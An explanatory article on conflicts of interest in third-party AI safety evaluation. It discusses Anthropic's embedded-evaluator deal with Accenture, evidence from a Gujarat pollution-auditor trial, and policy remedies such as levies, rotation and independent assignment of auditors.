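On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes testing Anthropic's models and their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

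The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture helps promote Anthropic's products to other businesses. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe for a common business use, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain the finding to customers it had encouraged to buy Claude. NPR notes that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

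On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter about embedded evaluators. The letter, as quoted by The Straits Times, set three minimum conditions: evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, "should not have other significant ...", and should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings.

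The letter doesn't rule out an ordinary fee, so Anthropic can pay Accenture and still meet the condition on payment. The condition on other business is much harder to meet, unless the joint business group is too small to count as "significant". Anthropic's own standard may be stricter. Boero reports that the company wants evaluators to own no Anthropic shares and not to depend on it financially or operationally.

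Accenture has many other clients, so it could survive losing Anthropic's evaluation fee more easily than a small non-profit could. Its agreement is also non-exclusive, so it can evaluate other developers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. But the firm would probably worry more about losing the wider partnership than the fee. Keeping Faculty's pay and promotions separate from Claude sales would help, though Accenture's top managers would still be responsible for both Faculty and Claude sales.

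### An evaluator that the client might buy

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by thezvi. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways.

The refusal is some evidence of independence, but the possibility of a sale can influence an evaluator even if no sale happens. A founder who owned 10% of a company worth $5 billion would have $500 million at stake, far more than any plausible audit fee. The conflict matters less at Goodfire because its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, but it would matter a great deal if Goodfire had to judge whether OpenAI's safety claims were true.

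A non-profit such as METR has no shares to sell, but a developer can still hire its staff. An audit contract could bar the evaluator from discussing its own sale to the developer during the audit and for a year or two afterwards. It could also require the evaluator's lead staff to wait before taking a job with the developer.

### What happened when Gujarat changed the rules

The best experimental evidence on paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year randomised trial with the state's environmental regulator. Under the ordinary system, each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

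1. They assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
3. They sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements.
4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Auditors under the ordinary system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. Auditors under the new rules were much less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit. The factories they audited then cut their emissions, presumably because their operators expected the regulator to see accurate figures.

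This is strong evidence that auditors' honesty depends partly on who chooses, pays and checks them. But the trial tested the changes largely as a package, so it can't show that central payment alone would have worked. A developer that paid its audit fees into a shared fund but still chose its own auditor would be adopting only part of the reform.

### Does the result apply to AI?

Gujarat had enough auditors to assign them to its many factories at random. This would be harder in frontier AI, which has a handful of developers and, according to Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom, a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. Few of these could handle every kind of audit, so random assignment could send a biosecurity specialist to investigate a hacking incident, and the report would be of little value even though it was independent.

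A second team can also repeat a pollution measurement more easily than a judgement about AI risk. Two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a vague threshold, so paying them to agree could encourage both to give cautious answers. Gujarat's factories also had a legal limit to meet and a regulator that could punish them, while most frontier developers have neither for the risks that evaluators study.

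Repeat checks still suit narrow factual claims, such as a published virology score. Suppose a neutral body picked one in five such audits at random and sent a second evaluator to examine the same logs. An auditor that approved four false scores would have about a 59% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The original audit contract would have to allow the second evaluator this access.

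The general lesson about incentives probably applies to AI evaluators, but the size of the effect may differ. Nobody has run a comparable trial with them, and there are too few AI developers for a good one.

### Separating the auditor from the client

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy | Developers pay into a common fund, so none can reward its own auditor | Who chooses the auditor |
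| Philanthropic funding | The auditor needs no fee from its client | Donors' own interests, and the developer's control of access |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't pick a lenient auditor | Whether enough auditors have the right skills |
| Rotation | A new auditor may notice what the last one missed | The time each newcomer needs to learn the systems |
| Fixed terms | The developer can't dismiss an auditor over one bad report | The auditor's hope of renewal |
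| Ban on other business | The auditor has no consulting or sales income to protect | Dependence on the audit work itself |

Funding is probably the easiest of these problems to solve. A 0.1% levy on the revenue of developers that together earn $100 billion a year would raise $100 million annually, enough for about 100 moderate audits at the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate. Large developers could easily afford the levy but might lobby to keep it small.

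Philanthropy is quicker because it doesn't require a new law, but donors have interests too. AVERI has accepted money from employees of leading AI companies, and Open Philanthropy, an early funder of Apollo Research, had also funded OpenAI.

Selection is harder to reform because developers want to know who will get access. A 2024 open letter proposed a compromise in which independent reviewers would assess outside safety researchers' applications for access, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). The same approach could work for audits. The reviewers would choose a qualified evaluator, and the developer could object only for specific reasons, such as poor security or work for a rival.

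Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it has not worked with before, while they learn how its models operate. If the company had to change evaluators every year, it might always have one with weak publication rights. Rotation would therefore work better if every evaluator had the same publication rights from the start.

Some security measures also make evaluators more dependent on their clients. In October, Reuters reported that developers and evaluators were discussing whether to bar people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but an evaluator with only one client has more to lose by offending it. METR's arrangement at Anthropic is a better solution. According to Boero, METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, so METR can keep several clients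 without sharing their secrets internally.

The new laws leave developers a lot of choice over who audits them. In Illinois, large developers will commission their own audits from 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains. The federal FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but still let each developer choose which one to hire. Licensing would keep out the least competent firms, but a developer could still look for the most lenient of the rest. A public body that assigned auditors for fixed terms and paid them from a levy would be much closer to the Gujarat reform.

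### The shortage of evaluators

Developers can reply that strict independence rules would exclude everyone qualified to do the work. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers. Anthropic has also argued for years that the field needs money. *Anthropic cherche à financer une génération nouvelle et plus complète de benchmarks* reports that when the company offered in July 2024 to pay outside organisations to develop evaluations, it said that demand exceeded supply and that its funding would benefit the whole field.

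The shortage is a good reason to pay evaluators and to accept some former employees. Anthropic's planned investment averages at least $200 million a year, which could train a lot of people. But the shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic has to choose the recipient, or why an evaluator should also promote its products. The company could give the same money to an independent fund, though setting one up would take time. Anthropic says it is paying Accenture directly because the work is urgent. This justifies a temporary arrangement, preferably with a published end date.

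Demand created by law might also ease the shortage. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that the FRONTIER Act would create a market for independent verification and draw in engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. Germany's technical inspection associations, known as TÜV, began in a similar way. Koivula and Tlaie explain that after a brewery boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Insuring the boilers gave the association a financial reason to find faults.

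### Do evaluations mainly serve the companies?

The harshest critics think outside evaluation does more harm than good. In *How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI argues that evaluations make sense only if the law stops companies from deploying dangerous models. Without such a law, the adviser argues, evaluators test products for free, lend the companies credibility and draw effort away from campaigns for regulation. The adviser also says insiders at evaluation organisations fear losing access if they criticise developers.

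The claim about regulation is only partly right. Illinois has since passed its audit requirement, and AVERI endorsed the bill. One reader replied to the essay that a law is easier to pass when competent evaluators already exist, and the Illinois act relies on auditors following accepted practice. But the essay's deeper criticism still applies, because the act requires an audit without letting the auditor stop a release.

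The author also says that evaluators expect outsiders to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. In its risk reports, Anthropic does take on the burden of arguing that its models pose little risk. But it failed to prove its case in the report METR reviewed in May 2026, and an unpaid evaluator supplied some of the missing evidence from its own tests.

Evaluators have also changed what the public knows. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one of its risk reports, and METR later publicly disagreed with the company about a warning threshold. Neither is a good example of an evaluator giving a developer free publicity. But METR worried about future invitations while it drafted the Hugging Face report, which supports the argument about access.

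It is hard to tell whether evaluations make the public too trusting. The UK AI Security Institute says it does not aim to designate any system as "safe", but a developer can mention the institute's tests in a launch announcement without repeating that warning. A contract could require a developer that quotes a favourable finding to print the evaluator's main caveats beside it.
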